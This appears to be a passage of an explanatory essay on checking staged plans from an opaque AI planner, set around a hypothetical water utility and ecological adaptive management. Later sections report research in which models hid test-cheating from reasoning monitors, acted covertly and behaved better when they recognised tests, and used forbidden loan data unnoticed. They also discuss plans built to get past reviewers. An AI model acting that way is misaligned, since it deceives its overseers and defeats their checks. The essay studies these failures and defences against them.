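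If stopping is free and stage one does no harm of its own, the most the water company can lose by trying stage one and then stopping is 10. The most it can lose by completing both stages is 160. Neither figure depends on q or on the probability that the plan is good. Under a strict max-min rule, the company would not start, because doing nothing loses 0 in this example. But the directors could adopt a looser rule and decide that they can afford to lose 10 to find out more. They might waste that money, but they would not be relying on an invented probability to justify risking the water supply.

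The break-even figure is similarly useful when the engineers cannot estimate q. They may still be confident that it is above 0.29, perhaps because the review will rely on only a few weeks of readings. In that case, on these figures, they should turn down the plan, however promising it looks. The OECD adds that waiting may reveal something about the probabilities even when nobody knows them, but warns that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve that ignorance.

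The engineers need evidence beyond the planner's assurance that stage one can't do more than 10 of damage. They may be able to get it without understanding the chemistry. For example, confining a trial to one small district would limit how many people the new treatment could harm. Joining the two networks makes such a limit harder to justify because any harm could spread to more places.

Doing nothing can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where both emissions and spending to reduce them can be irreversible. If the bacteria in the pipes could kill someone, valuing the choice not to start at zero leaves out an irreversible loss. The company would have to set a limit on that loss as well, and it might find that waiting for a better plan was more dangerous than starting.

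The limit of 10 also lasts only until the reviewers approve stage two. After that, the company could lose 160, and its protection is a review with an unknown false pass rate. It could try to keep the limit low by dividing stage two into smaller stages, each with a maximum loss it could afford. That would be easier with a chemical treatment, which crews can introduce district by district, than with a treatment works, which may not treat any water until it is nearly complete.

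## Running each stage as an experiment

Roberts and Weitzman's investor accepts whatever information each stage provides. People who practise *adaptive management* try to learn more from each stage by treating a policy as a series of experiments. They design each stage to answer a question and use the answer to choose the next stage. The approach comes from ecology, where people manage forests and fisheries that they only partly understand and cannot bring into a laboratory.

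The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described this approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, summarized the book in *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), which explains how a project might run over a year. Scientists, managers and people with opposing interests meet for a few days to define a problem and sketch a computer model of it. They work out what they most need to know, do the research, and meet again to improve the model and compare policies. Monitoring continues after the managers choose a policy, because everyone expects some predictions to fail.

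Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who worked with Holling, developed the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Managers write down rival models of the system and look for an action whose results would differ depending on which model is right. They carry it out, measure what happens, and revise their beliefs and the policy.

### Telling two explanations apart

The water company's planner claims that stage one will kill the bacteria living in the pipe deposits. A rival explanation is that joining the networks will only dilute the contamination at the sampling points. Suppose the reviewers think each explanation equally likely. Tests at the usual points have a 0.9 chance of coming out clean if the planner is right, and a 0.8 chance if the water is merely diluted. If the tests do come out clean, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the planner is right:

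(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The good news has hardly changed the probability that the planner is right, because it was likely under both explanations. Suppose crews instead cut out short lengths of pipe and test the deposits on the walls. The chance of finding the deposits clean is 0.9 if the planner is right, but only 0.1 if the water is merely diluted. A clean result would raise the probability that the planner is right from 0.5 to 0.9, so the company would learn far more from the same stage.

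### Passive and active learning

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways of learning from a policy. In trial and error, people start with largely haphazard choices and keep those that work. In *passive* adaptive management, they fit a single best model to the data, act as if it were true, and update it as more data arrive. In *active* adaptive management, they keep several candidate models and choose actions partly to test them.

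Passive learning mixes up the effects of a policy with those of everything else that changed at the same time. Scientists have monitored some fisheries for more than 50 years and still argue about whether fishing or the environment caused the stocks to fall. The water company would have the same trouble if it changed the chemistry everywhere in October, because bacteria grow more slowly in cold water and the January counts might fall anyway.

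A passive manager can also follow a wrong model indefinitely. Suppose managers hold a fish population at its present size because they believe this size gives the best catch. If a population twice as large would give a better catch, the yearly figures won't show it, because both theories predict the same steady catch unless the managers let the population grow.

In the Florida Everglades, for example, wading birds had declined drastically, and in 1985 managers adopted a plan to release water into the national park in a more natural seasonal pattern. They assumed that the unnatural pattern had caused the decline. Walters and Holling point out that at least one species might instead have moved its nests to the Carolinas, or that the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system that farms and towns had since drained. If either was true, the birds would not recover, and monitoring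 inside the park would not show why. If the managers had listed these other explanations at the start, they might have measured different things over a much larger area.

Walters and Holling use a small table to weigh the possible gains and losses from active learning. They set the long-term value of the current fishing policy at 1. Letting the stock grow as an experiment is worth 2 if a larger stock is better, but only 0.5 if it isn't, because fishermen give up catch for nothing. The experiment has the higher expected value unless the managers think it more than two-thirds likely that the present stock is already the best size. A manager who cares mainly about the worst outcome would refuse it, and so would one who places little value on future catches.

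Some of their results are hard to reconcile with the advice to take small steps. In the cases that researchers had computed by 1990, the best policy each year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments reduced the average catch and yielded little information, because natural variation hid their effects. Lindblom's official learns from small changes only if he can detect their effects. In a drinking-water supply, however, a change large enough to be informative may also hurt people.

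### Several districts, several starting dates

One way around this dilemma is to make a large change in a small place. Managers with several similar lakes or districts can treat some and leave the others alone. Walters and Holling consider a case with ten units and a new policy that would improve results by 20% if it works and halve them if it doesn't. Managers who have to treat all ten alike, and expect to learn nothing, should try the policy only if its chance of failure is below 2 in 7 (about 0.29). If they can treat some units and learn from the comparison, they should treat all ten up to a chance of about 0.45, and fewer as the chance rises further. They learn less when the same weather affects every unit. The calculation also assumes that the new policy's effects disappear within about a year, which the water company can't assume about disturbed deposits.

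Using districts would also help separate the effects of the two changes in stage one. The company could leave one district as it is, change only the chemistry in a second, change only the flow in a third, as joining the networks would, and make both changes in a fourth. Comparing the districts would show which change was responsible for an effect, including any effect that needs both, as with OpenAI's two proteins.

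Even a comparison with untreated units can leave room for excuses. In 1974, Canada began a $300 million programme to increase its salmon stocks, with ten years set aside for pilot studies. Most of the early money went into large hatcheries. They did well at first, but later far fewer of their fish survived at sea. The programme's biologists blamed warm water in the North Pacific. Critics replied that wild salmon in the same water had not declined consistently. The biologists then suggested that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth, perhaps because of disease. According to Walters and Holling, the only way to settle the matter was to open other hatcheries in later years and see whether they declined in the same way, which would have taken at least 25 years.

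They recommend a *staircase* design, in which managers start the treatment at different times in different places. This would help the water company trace its sleeper effect, the lead that reaches the taps 18 months after the chemistry changes. If three districts switch in months 0, 6 and 12, the lead will appear in months 18, 24 and 30, and the reviewers can see that it follows the switch. If it appears in all three in the same month, they should look for another cause. But all three districts would already be using the new chemistry when the first lead appeared, so the staggered dates would identify the cause without preventing the harm. To protect the later districts, the company would have to leave more than 18 months between switches.

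Operators who carry out an opaque plan on a single network have no such comparison. Walters and Holling call it a false premise that people can learn by applying different policies to a whole system one after another. They say that fisheries managers have a long and sad experience of trying this.

### A repository that nobody can test in advance

Unlike fisheries managers, engineers who bury nuclear waste cannot hope to see how their experiment ends, because the waste has to stay isolated for many thousands of years. The US National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) contains a detailed design for checkpoints under these conditions. The Department of Energy had asked for advice on building a deep underground repository in stages, with its planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada in mind. Since nobody alive would learn whether the repository had worked, the council's committee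 instead defined a successful programme as one that reaches enough technical and public agreement to start putting waste underground, and then keeps improving how it does so.

The committee contrasts two ways of using stages. Under *linear staging*, managers follow one predetermined path to a fully defined end. They use the stages mainly as milestones for reviewing progress, cost and schedule, and they reconsider the path only when events force them to. Under *adaptive staging*, they start with a reference plan that they expect to change, and what they learn in one stage determines the next. The number of checkpoints doesn't determine which kind a programme is. The water company's plan would be linear if its reviewers checked only whether crews had finished stage one on time and within budget.

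Adaptive staging requires seven attributes, and the committee insists on having all of them at once:

- systematic learning: each stage has explicit questions to answer
- flexibility: managers are able and willing to reconsider earlier decisions
- reversibility: they can return to an earlier stage, with fallback positions already planned
- transparency: outsiders can follow decisions as managers make them
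- auditability: outsiders can check the reasons afterwards
- integrity: managers report results accurately and label their assumptions and uncertainties
- responsiveness: the schedule leaves time to act on new information

Managers can use a set of 12 questions to help decide whether a project needs to be run this way. The questions include whether the project is unprecedented, whether its consequences are uncertain and slow to appear, and whether people distrust those in charge. For the Apollo moon programme, Schulman's example of a project that cannot proceed by small steps, the answer was a clear yes to only two questions, and the programme succeeded with linear staging. For the International Space Station, the answer was yes to seven. NASA promised the station in 1984 for $8 billion within a decade, but 18 years later it was unfinished, less capable than planned and likely to cost more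 than $40 billion. The committee chose these examples knowing how the projects had turned out, so the examples show how the questions apply but don't test them.

An opaque plan like the water company's would score high on uncertainty and delay. But one of the questions is whether there is an immediate emergency. If there is, such as contaminated water that is already killing patients, the committee accepts that a linear approach may be necessary.

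### Decision Points and the safety case

At a *Decision Point*, the managers gather and assess everything learned so far. They draw up options for what to do next, which must include going back to an earlier stage, and reassess safety given those options. They then publish their findings, discuss them with the public and other interested groups, decide, and publish their reasons. They must examine a decision to go back as rigorously as a decision to go on.

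The main purpose of a Decision Point is to stop a series of small decisions, each made on narrow grounds, from leading the programme onto an unsound path. Work doesn't always have to stop for one. In one of the National Research Council's imagined cases, a construction accident leads managers to halt the digging and schedule an extra Decision Point, while crews keep placing waste in finished tunnels.

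Managers organise these reviews around the *safety case*, which is the full set of arguments that the repository will be safe. It includes calculations, the assumptions behind them, the remaining uncertainties, and an explanation that non-experts can follow. Because nobody can test the repository over its full lifetime, the managers also use indirect evidence. For example, they can compare their models with ancient uranium deposits, where a similar process has occurred naturally over a very long time.

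To update the safety case, the managers reassess how confident they are that they understand the system, which doesn't necessarily require repeating every calculation. If new evidence casts doubt on the material of the waste containers, they can keep using that material, switch to a better one for future containers, replace the containers already underground, or wait for more evidence. When a result contradicts an assumption that matters for safety, they must either revise the programme or change the safety case, perhaps by showing that the feared failure is impossible. Changing the safety case would also allow people to explain away bad news. The committee suggests peer review and repeated testing as ways to set standards for what counts as disproof.

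The committee would also build separate underground areas for learning. In a test facility, engineers could test components to failure, well away from the main store of waste. A pilot facility would try out the chosen design with a small amount of waste, and a demonstration facility would let people monitor a finished section for decades. The committee says that none of this can directly demonstrate long-term safety.

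Under adaptive staging, the programme has to pay for monitoring, a permanent research staff, and enough surface storage to take waste back if something goes wrong. If nothing does, linear staging is probably cheaper. The committee expected adaptive staging to avoid expensive mistakes over the long run but could not prove that it would, and called it "an untried approach". Funders would have to pay for early stages with no guarantee of reaching later ones. Opponents could use every Decision Point to delay the programme, and local people might see a small first stage as a trick to establish the site.

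Yucca Mountain did not provide the missing test, and its repository has not been built. In 2003, the National Research Council judged that the department's approach "remains essentially Linear". The department applied for a construction licence in 2008, tried to withdraw the application in 2010 under a new president, and lost its funding for the project in 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had stopped for policy reasons, not safety reasons. In 2015, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished reviewing the design and found that it met most requirements, but the department still lacked the land and water rights it needed.

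### The floods at Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, in Arizona, traps nearly all the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon, so the sandbars along the river have shrunk. In March and April 1996, the dam's operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for seven days to lift sand from the riverbed and deposit it on the banks. They assumed that sand from tributaries below the dam built up on the bed over several years, so the exact timing of a flood would not matter much.

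The sandbars grew, and many people called the flood a success. But scientists had also measured the sand in the water, and found that its concentration fell during the flood. Much of the new sand high on the banks had come from the lower parts of existing bars, not from the riverbed. Other measurements showed that the river carried fresh tributary sand away within weeks or months. *Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis* (David Rubin and colleagues, 2002) concluded that the original assumption was wrong. If the reviewers had looked only at the size of the bars, they might have kept releasing floods when there was little new sand to move.

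The corrected theory predicted that a flood would work best soon after a tributary had delivered sand. Operators tried this in November 2004, releasing about 1,160 cubic metres per second for 60 hours. Bars near the new sand grew more than they had in 1996, while those farther downstream did not. More sand was available for a third flood in March 2008, which built bars over a longer stretch, though they lost much of the gain within months. In 2012, the Department of the Interior adopted a rule that allowed a flood whenever enough fresh sand had arrived, and operators had released six more by April 2023.

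The 2008 flood also had an unwelcome side effect. Josh Korman and colleagues (2011) found more than four times as many young rainbow trout that summer as they would have expected from the number of eggs. Trout compete with the humpback chub, a rare native fish, and eat its young.

An earlier attempt to protect the chub suffered from the confusion that Walters and Holling warned about. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed more than 23,000 non-native fish, mostly trout, from a stretch of the river. Trout numbers there fell by about 90%, and the chub increased. But trout were also declining elsewhere, and the river had warmed because drought had lowered the reservoir behind the dam. Lewis Coggins and colleagues (2011) could not tell how much of the chub's recovery the removal had caused.

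### Programmes that never ran an experiment

Glen Canyon is unusual because its managers carried out large experiments and changed their policy as a result. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed about 100 attempts at adaptive management. In most of them nobody ever ran an experiment, and most of the few that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. He blamed these failures on a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising such programmes.

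Martin Westgate and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems*, found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, and published monitoring data supported just 13. The true number is probably higher, since some managers may have learned a great deal without publishing it. Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson (2011), in *Pathology and Failure in the Design and Implementation of Adaptive Management*, describe programmes that go wrong because managers suppress surprises, plan endlessly without acting, or run the experiment and then don't use the results.

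These reviews show that organisations seldom manage to do adaptive management, but they are much weaker evidence about how well it works when they do. The National Research Council cites the political scientist Kai Lee, who similarly found it more influential as an idea than as a practical way to understand ecosystems. Lee thought people should use it only after the disputing parties had agreed on the questions to answer. The water company may find this easier than the managers of a river that several states, power companies and tribes depend on, because it owns its network and already tests its water.

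### What the water company could do

The company could use much of the method without understanding the planner's chemistry. Before stage one, it could ask the planner to write down a forecast range for the bacteria count in each district and month, and to list what should not change. Someone outside the company would keep a copy. Without a written record, no one could clearly show that the forecast had failed, though how much a correct forecast proves is a separate question.

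The reviewers would also set their criteria in advance, as medical researchers do with stopping rules for clinical trials. They might decide to continue only if the deposits in at least eight of ten pipe samples are clean and lead stays below the legal limit for two years. The company would return to the old chemistry in any district where lead rises above that limit, and would repeat the stage if the result falls in between. Crews could draw lots to decide which districts go first, an outside laboratory could test the samples, and the company could keep the old treatment equipment ready.

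Finding the right rival explanations is harder. The engineers can list some general ones for any plan: the weather changed, the measurements are misleading, the improvement won't last, or only one part of the plan was needed. But Walters and Holling warn that it is easy to write testable hypotheses and hard to find relevant ones. Nobody would think to test for lead unless they suspected that the chemistry could release it. The engineers could ask the planner or a different AI system for more possibilities, but they couldn't tell whether the list left out the most dangerous one.

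The engineers would need the same missing knowledge to judge how likely each result is under each explanation. Somebody who understands what the treatment does to bacteria has to supply the 0.9 and 0.1 for clean deposits. The scientists in the Grand Canyon knew why it mattered that the sand in the water was running out, but the engineers might record an equally important surprise without recognising its importance.

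The safety case is the most difficult part, because it is supposed to explain why the finished system will be safe, and the company has no explanation that its own engineers can judge. The engineers could write a narrower case for stage one alone, perhaps based on tests showing that the valves between the networks still close, that the old works can still supply the whole city, and that the new chemistry has stayed within one small district. This case could justify trying stage one without explaining why the plan should work, but the company would need a different case before it closed the old works.

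## The case that checking the steps does not check the plan

The water company might write a sound case for stage one and another for stage two and still have no case for the plan as a whole. Some AI safety researchers think extra checkpoints can't solve this problem. In their view, a plan's danger comes from the result the planner selected it for, and that result may not be visible in any single step.

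Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out most of this argument in September 2021 in a written discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expects AI systems far more capable than people to kill everyone by default. Ngo thought the danger was real but was much less sure of that outcome. They had in mind tasks far harder than cleaning a water supply, such as designing molecular machines that build copies of themselves.

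### The argument step by step

Ngo asked whether it would help if an AI system only wrote plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky thought it would help very little. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan that can succeed at a very hard task comes from a search. Something considers many courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and keeps one with a high-scoring result.
2. The danger depends on what the search selects. If the score differs from what people want, a plan that is very good at raising the score can be very bad for them.
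3. People who carry out the plan become part of the mechanism that brings about the result. A planner with no hands can use theirs.
4. When people can refuse, plans with acceptable early steps get further than others. The search may therefore select a plan partly because its early steps look acceptable.

If all this is true, a reviewer who approves every step has learned little about where the plan leads. Ngo supplied much of the fourth step when he guessed Yudkowsky would object that feedback on plans teaches a system to write plans that get good feedback. Yudkowsky thought the danger would remain even if developers avoided that problem.

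None of this requires a scheming mind. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a broken time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. A similar machine for the water company would print whichever plan leads to the lowest bacteria counts. That plan might clean the pipes, or it might dilute the samples or make the water too poisonous for anything to live in.

Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) gives a partly fictional account of his conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the workable plans involve gaining money, equipment or power, because these help with almost any large task. Most ways of gaining them conflict with what people value. Even if an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions,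 were honest, its answer would still have to come from this list.

Arnold then imagines a researcher who promises to read the plans and throw out any that are harmful. She may not be able to tell which ones are, and she may have to read very many before she finds a good one.

### How common the bad plans are

Even a careful reviewer can approve mostly harmful plans when harmless ones are rare. Suppose one workable plan in a thousand is harmless, and reviewers pass 90% of harmless plans and 10% of harmful ones. Fewer than 1% of the plans that pass would be harmless. If half of the workable plans were harmless to begin with, 90% of the plans that pass would be harmless.

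But no planner picks from Wentworth's list at random. A language model trained on human writing will tend to produce the sort of plan people write, and further training changes which plans are likely. So we can't work out how many of the likely plans are harmful by counting the possible ones.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pressed Yudkowsky on this point in a discussion two months later. He agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that this is a major reason for fear. But he thought such reasoning was dangerous only if it served a bad goal, and he saw a fair chance that developers would get the goal right enough without much special effort. He saw no strong reason either way on whether good behaviour on safe tasks would carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected the system's abilities to carry over, but not its acceptance of correction.

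Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, explained this expectation by comparing a strong plan to a laser that must hit a distant target. The plan must correct for fog that scatters the beam and mirrors that redirect it. A person who tries to stop the plan is like more fog, so people are asking for a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except their own. A checkpoint is interference of this kind. Soares said the point also applies to flexible plans, because if people and an AI system keep revising their course together and succeed, they are still steering around obstacles.

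The analogy shows that the danger is plausible, but not that it is likely. A thermostat corrects for an open window but does nothing to prevent someone from switching it off. Soares could answer that a thermostat has only one response, whereas a planner that searches widely enough will also come across ways to influence people. How widely a planner has to search depends on the task.

### Human hands and human judgement

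Yudkowsky compared an AI system that sends DNA sequences directly to a laboratory with one whose operators read the sequences and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious gain in safety from the second arrangement. His point holds for operators who only copy the sequences, but reviewers at a checkpoint can order tests, wait or refuse.

Shah thought that leaving the work to people made a real difference, because a written plan could cause human extinction only if it was too complicated for them to realise where it was leading. Human execution therefore raises the level of ability at which a planner becomes dangerous, even if it doesn't remove the danger. Yudkowsky replied that any plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous even if people carried it out, and that a planner too weak to produce such a plan would be useless.

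In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued more generally that people can't inspect an AI system's output and tell whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a real world that people only partly understand. If people could foresee every effect of a system's plans in some field, he argued, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He also gave the example of someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

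She could, however, build one and feel the air. Doctors began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s with little idea of how it worked, because they could watch patients fall asleep and wake up. They could also repeat the test on thousands of patients and learn from the deaths. The water company could survive a failed trial in one district, but Yudkowsky's main concern is with tasks where the first serious mistake kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it. His claim that people can't check a plan by reading it is true of many more plans than his claim that they can't check it at all.

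### Replacing "cure cancer"

Ngo responded to Wentworth's example by changing the task. In a comment on Arnold's account, he replaced "cure cancer" with each of the following:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
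- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend)
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without seeking power. Ngo was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy, but he wanted to know why it would also hold for curing cancer.

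One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a large company is hard and involves dealing with other people. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall there rather than at tasks half or ten times as difficult.

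Others pointed out that a chess program's designers can describe every position and define exactly what counts as winning. Without those limits, even chess could go wrong. One commenter imagined an oracle that advises a player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose. A reviewer would probably approve the question as small talk. Restricting the oracle to legal chess moves would prevent this, but nobody has a comparable list of permitted actions for founding a company.

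Another commenter thought the danger begins when a task requires outwitting people. A program might make a billion dollars by trading shares well, but to make it by selling a product in a crowded industry, it would have to outwit competitors, and it isn't a big step from there to outwitting its owners.

Ngo agreed that an extremely powerful system might do harm on any task, including chess, but he was asking about the first system able to do each task. People evolved to compete with one another, not to do science, so he thought an AI system could surpass them at science while remaining much worse at taking power. Yudkowsky thought the skills needed for the two overlapped too much for this to happen by default, just as a system that learns to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones. He said that nobody knew how to separate them and that there might not be time to find out,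 though he didn't claim it was impossible.

Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one abstract idea, and asked what it had predicted in advance. Successful predictions would help him tell a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but people judge probability theory by whether it fits the case in front of them, not by discoveries of that kind.

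Ngo's substitutions don't refute the argument, but they show that it lacks a threshold, since nobody in the exchange could say how hard a task has to be before the argument applies. GPT-5's cloning procedures surprised biologists and did no harm, which fits either view, because the work was contained and fairly easy. The water company's task is probably closer in difficulty to GPT-5's than to taking over a country, but it affects people's lives much more than work on a dish of bacteria does.

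Entanglement also makes it harder to write the plan out in advance. A plan with ten checkpoints and three possible results at each would need 59,049 branches to cover every case. Another commenter on Arnold's account argued that if a task is chaotic enough, an oracle can give a useful answer only by proposing another reasoning system that responds to events, or if operators return to it with each new observation. Either way, the operators have to trust whatever makes the later decisions, and approving the original plan doesn't settle whether they should. The commenter wasn't sure that curing cancer was that chaotic, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

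### Plans that people could recognise as safe

Soares has argued against relying on people to evaluate an AI system's outputs, saying they couldn't tell whether a plan powerful enough to end the danger from AI would work. In an online discussion, one participant objected that whether people can evaluate an output depends on what kind of output it is. If an AI system wrote a textbook on how to build safe AI, the participant argued, a group of able people could spend months looking for loopholes, and fooling them would be much harder than impressing one reader for an afternoon.

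Another participant replied that people can tell good plans from bad ones for some kinds of plan but only think they can for others, and may feel equally confident about both. To trust a plan, they therefore need another reason to believe that this planner wouldn't deceive them or search through dangerous plans. Their safety then depends on the planner being trustworthy rather than on their check. The objector still expected that people could identify some kinds of plan where they wouldn't easily be fooled, and accept only those.

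The reply is right that confidence proves little, but people don't always have to get their further reason from the planner. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, regardless of who wrote it or why. In this case, checking the steps does check the whole, because valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Yudkowsky accepted that if a single proof of this kind could save the world, there would be a plausible way to get one, but he didn't know of any proof that could.

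Engineers have no such guarantee for pipes, since two treatments can each be safe alone and harmful together. They could still define a class of plans that use only licensed chemicals at licensed doses, in a district of 500 customers who are drinking bottled water, with equipment that crews can remove within a day. They could check that a plan belongs to this class without trusting the planner, and their reasons for thinking the class safe would come from their own experience. Any plan that joined the two networks would fall outside the class. The class also might not include any treatment strong enough to get rid of the bacteria.

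### Misleading by intent and misleading by selection

In *misleading by intent*, a planner predicts that reviewers would refuse the plan if they understood it, and writes it so that they won't understand it. A plan can also mislead reviewers when nothing is trying to deceive them, because the search or training that produced it kept whatever passed review (*misleading by selection*).

Suppose a planner compares two plans by their final bacteria readings. The slow plan would score 100 if the company completed it, but its early readings are poor, so reviewers would let it finish only 30% of the time. The showy plan would score 60, but its early readings are good, so it would finish 90% of the time. If the planner scores each plan assuming it will be completed, the slow plan wins by 100 to 60. If the planner multiplies each score by the chance that reviewers let the plan finish, the showy plan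 wins by 54 to 30.

Two participants in another online discussion disagreed about which score a planner would use. One thought a system that only searches for good plans need not account for the effect of showing them to people. The other expected operators to reject and correct plans they disliked until the system in effect selected plans by how people respond to them.

Researchers have seen this kind of selection in training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. The model often wrote this openly in its reasoning, and a second model that read the reasoning caught much of the cheating. When the researchers penalised such reasoning during training, they eventually selected for reasoning that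 passed the check, and the model kept cheating without revealing it there.

In other experiments, the models' behaviour looks more intentional. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested two OpenAI models for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. One model, o3, acted covertly in 13% of tests before anti-scheming training and 0.4% after it. The researchers designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, so the 13% doesn't measure how often o3 acts covertly in ordinary use. The drop to 0.4% may also overstate the training's effect, because the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, and these results don't show how those would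 behave.

Staging works better against misleading by selection. A search that favours plans for passing certain tests gives them no special protection against other tests. If the water company receives the plan and then decides to test the pipe deposits, a plan that merely dilutes the contamination will probably fail. This advantage fades if the company keeps sending back the results and asking for a plan that passes, because the search then selects for passing the new test too. Developers can also try to remove the incentive in training.

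A planner that intends to mislead might foresee the new test, or delay the harm until after the last checkpoint at which reviewers could still prevent it. Every stage before that would go well, and the reviewers would grow more confident for no good reason. Staging still limits what such a planner can do early, and gives it more chances to make a mistake. But adding checkpoints helps much less than it seems. Five checkpoints that each let through half of all bad plans would together let through about 3% if their errors were independent. But if the planner knows what all five reviews will miss, a plan that gets past one may get past them all.

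## Taking only steps that the reviewer can justify

A search that keeps whatever scores well can be dangerous if the score is wrong. Some researchers therefore want to change the scoring so that proposing a step whose purpose reviewers can't see doesn't raise a planner's score. Developers would have to do this during training, long before any plan reaches the operators.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described such a system in a 2014 essay, reproduced on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, a person called Hugh oversees an AI system called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

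An action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so the less able of the two sets the limit. Hugh might still want Arthur's help, because Arthur only has to predict Hugh's ratings, which leaves Hugh free to oversee many such systems at once. The imagined Hugh can use assistants and powerful computers, and can spend hours on a choice that Arthur has to make in a second. He can also rate very small choices, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Together, billions of small choices that Hugh could defend might produce far better chess than he could play himself.

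Christiano expected errors in this arrangement to do less damage than errors in a goal. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly and people will probably notice, whereas a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

Hugh has to rate actions by what Arthur could have known. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. Hugh should approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or penalise crossing an unsafe bridge far more than avoiding a safe one. A water company that rated plans only by how they turned out would similarly give most reckless plans full marks.

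Christiano has also described what people give up by insisting on reasons they can follow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI system that defends its design for a particle accelerator with physics nobody understands. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and permanently rule out much of what the system could do for them.

### Removing the reward for preparation

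In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. It is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes the expected value of

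r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead favours the action that maximizes

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer looks far ahead, but the training does not. No reward from a later step ever counts towards an earlier one.

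Suppose a developer trains a planner on simulated water networks. In stage one, the planner can either scrub deposits off the pipes or join two networks in a way that dilutes the samples. Neither choice brings an immediate reward, but scrubbing leads to later readings worth 70 points and dilution to readings worth 95, so ordinary training (with γ set to 1) teaches the planner to dilute. Under MONA, an overseer who understands scrubbing rates it 60, her forecast of its later value. She sees no reason to join the networks, so she rates that 10. Training now favours scrubbing, even though she has never thought of dilution and couldn't have detected it.

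Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. A system has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and the change can affect its score. In ordinary training, joining the networks changes the pipes, the pipes change next year's readings, and those readings count towards the score for joining. Under MONA, the readings don't count towards that score, so preparing to exploit them doesn't raise it, though the planner may still be able to do so.

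The planner still has an incentive to influence the forecast itself. If it could write an explanation that persuaded the overseer to rate joining the networks 80 instead of 10, joining would become the top-rated option.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. In the first, a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code to pass them. The model already programmed well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model earned reward for code that passed its own tests.

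The researchers then ran the code against better tests that the model had never seen. Ordinary training had produced higher rewards than MONA but worse programs. Both versions of the model had tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

Both versions also received the same feedback at every step. Some developers already reward a system for each step of its work, which is called *process supervision*, and ordinary training did that here too. But it also counted the reward for the code towards the tests, so the model learned to write tests that looked respectable and made the code easy to write. Scoring each step doesn't remove the incentive to prepare an exploit if earlier steps are still rewarded for later results.

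In a loan application task, ordinary training taught a model to use forbidden information about applicants without a monitor noticing, but training with MONA did not.

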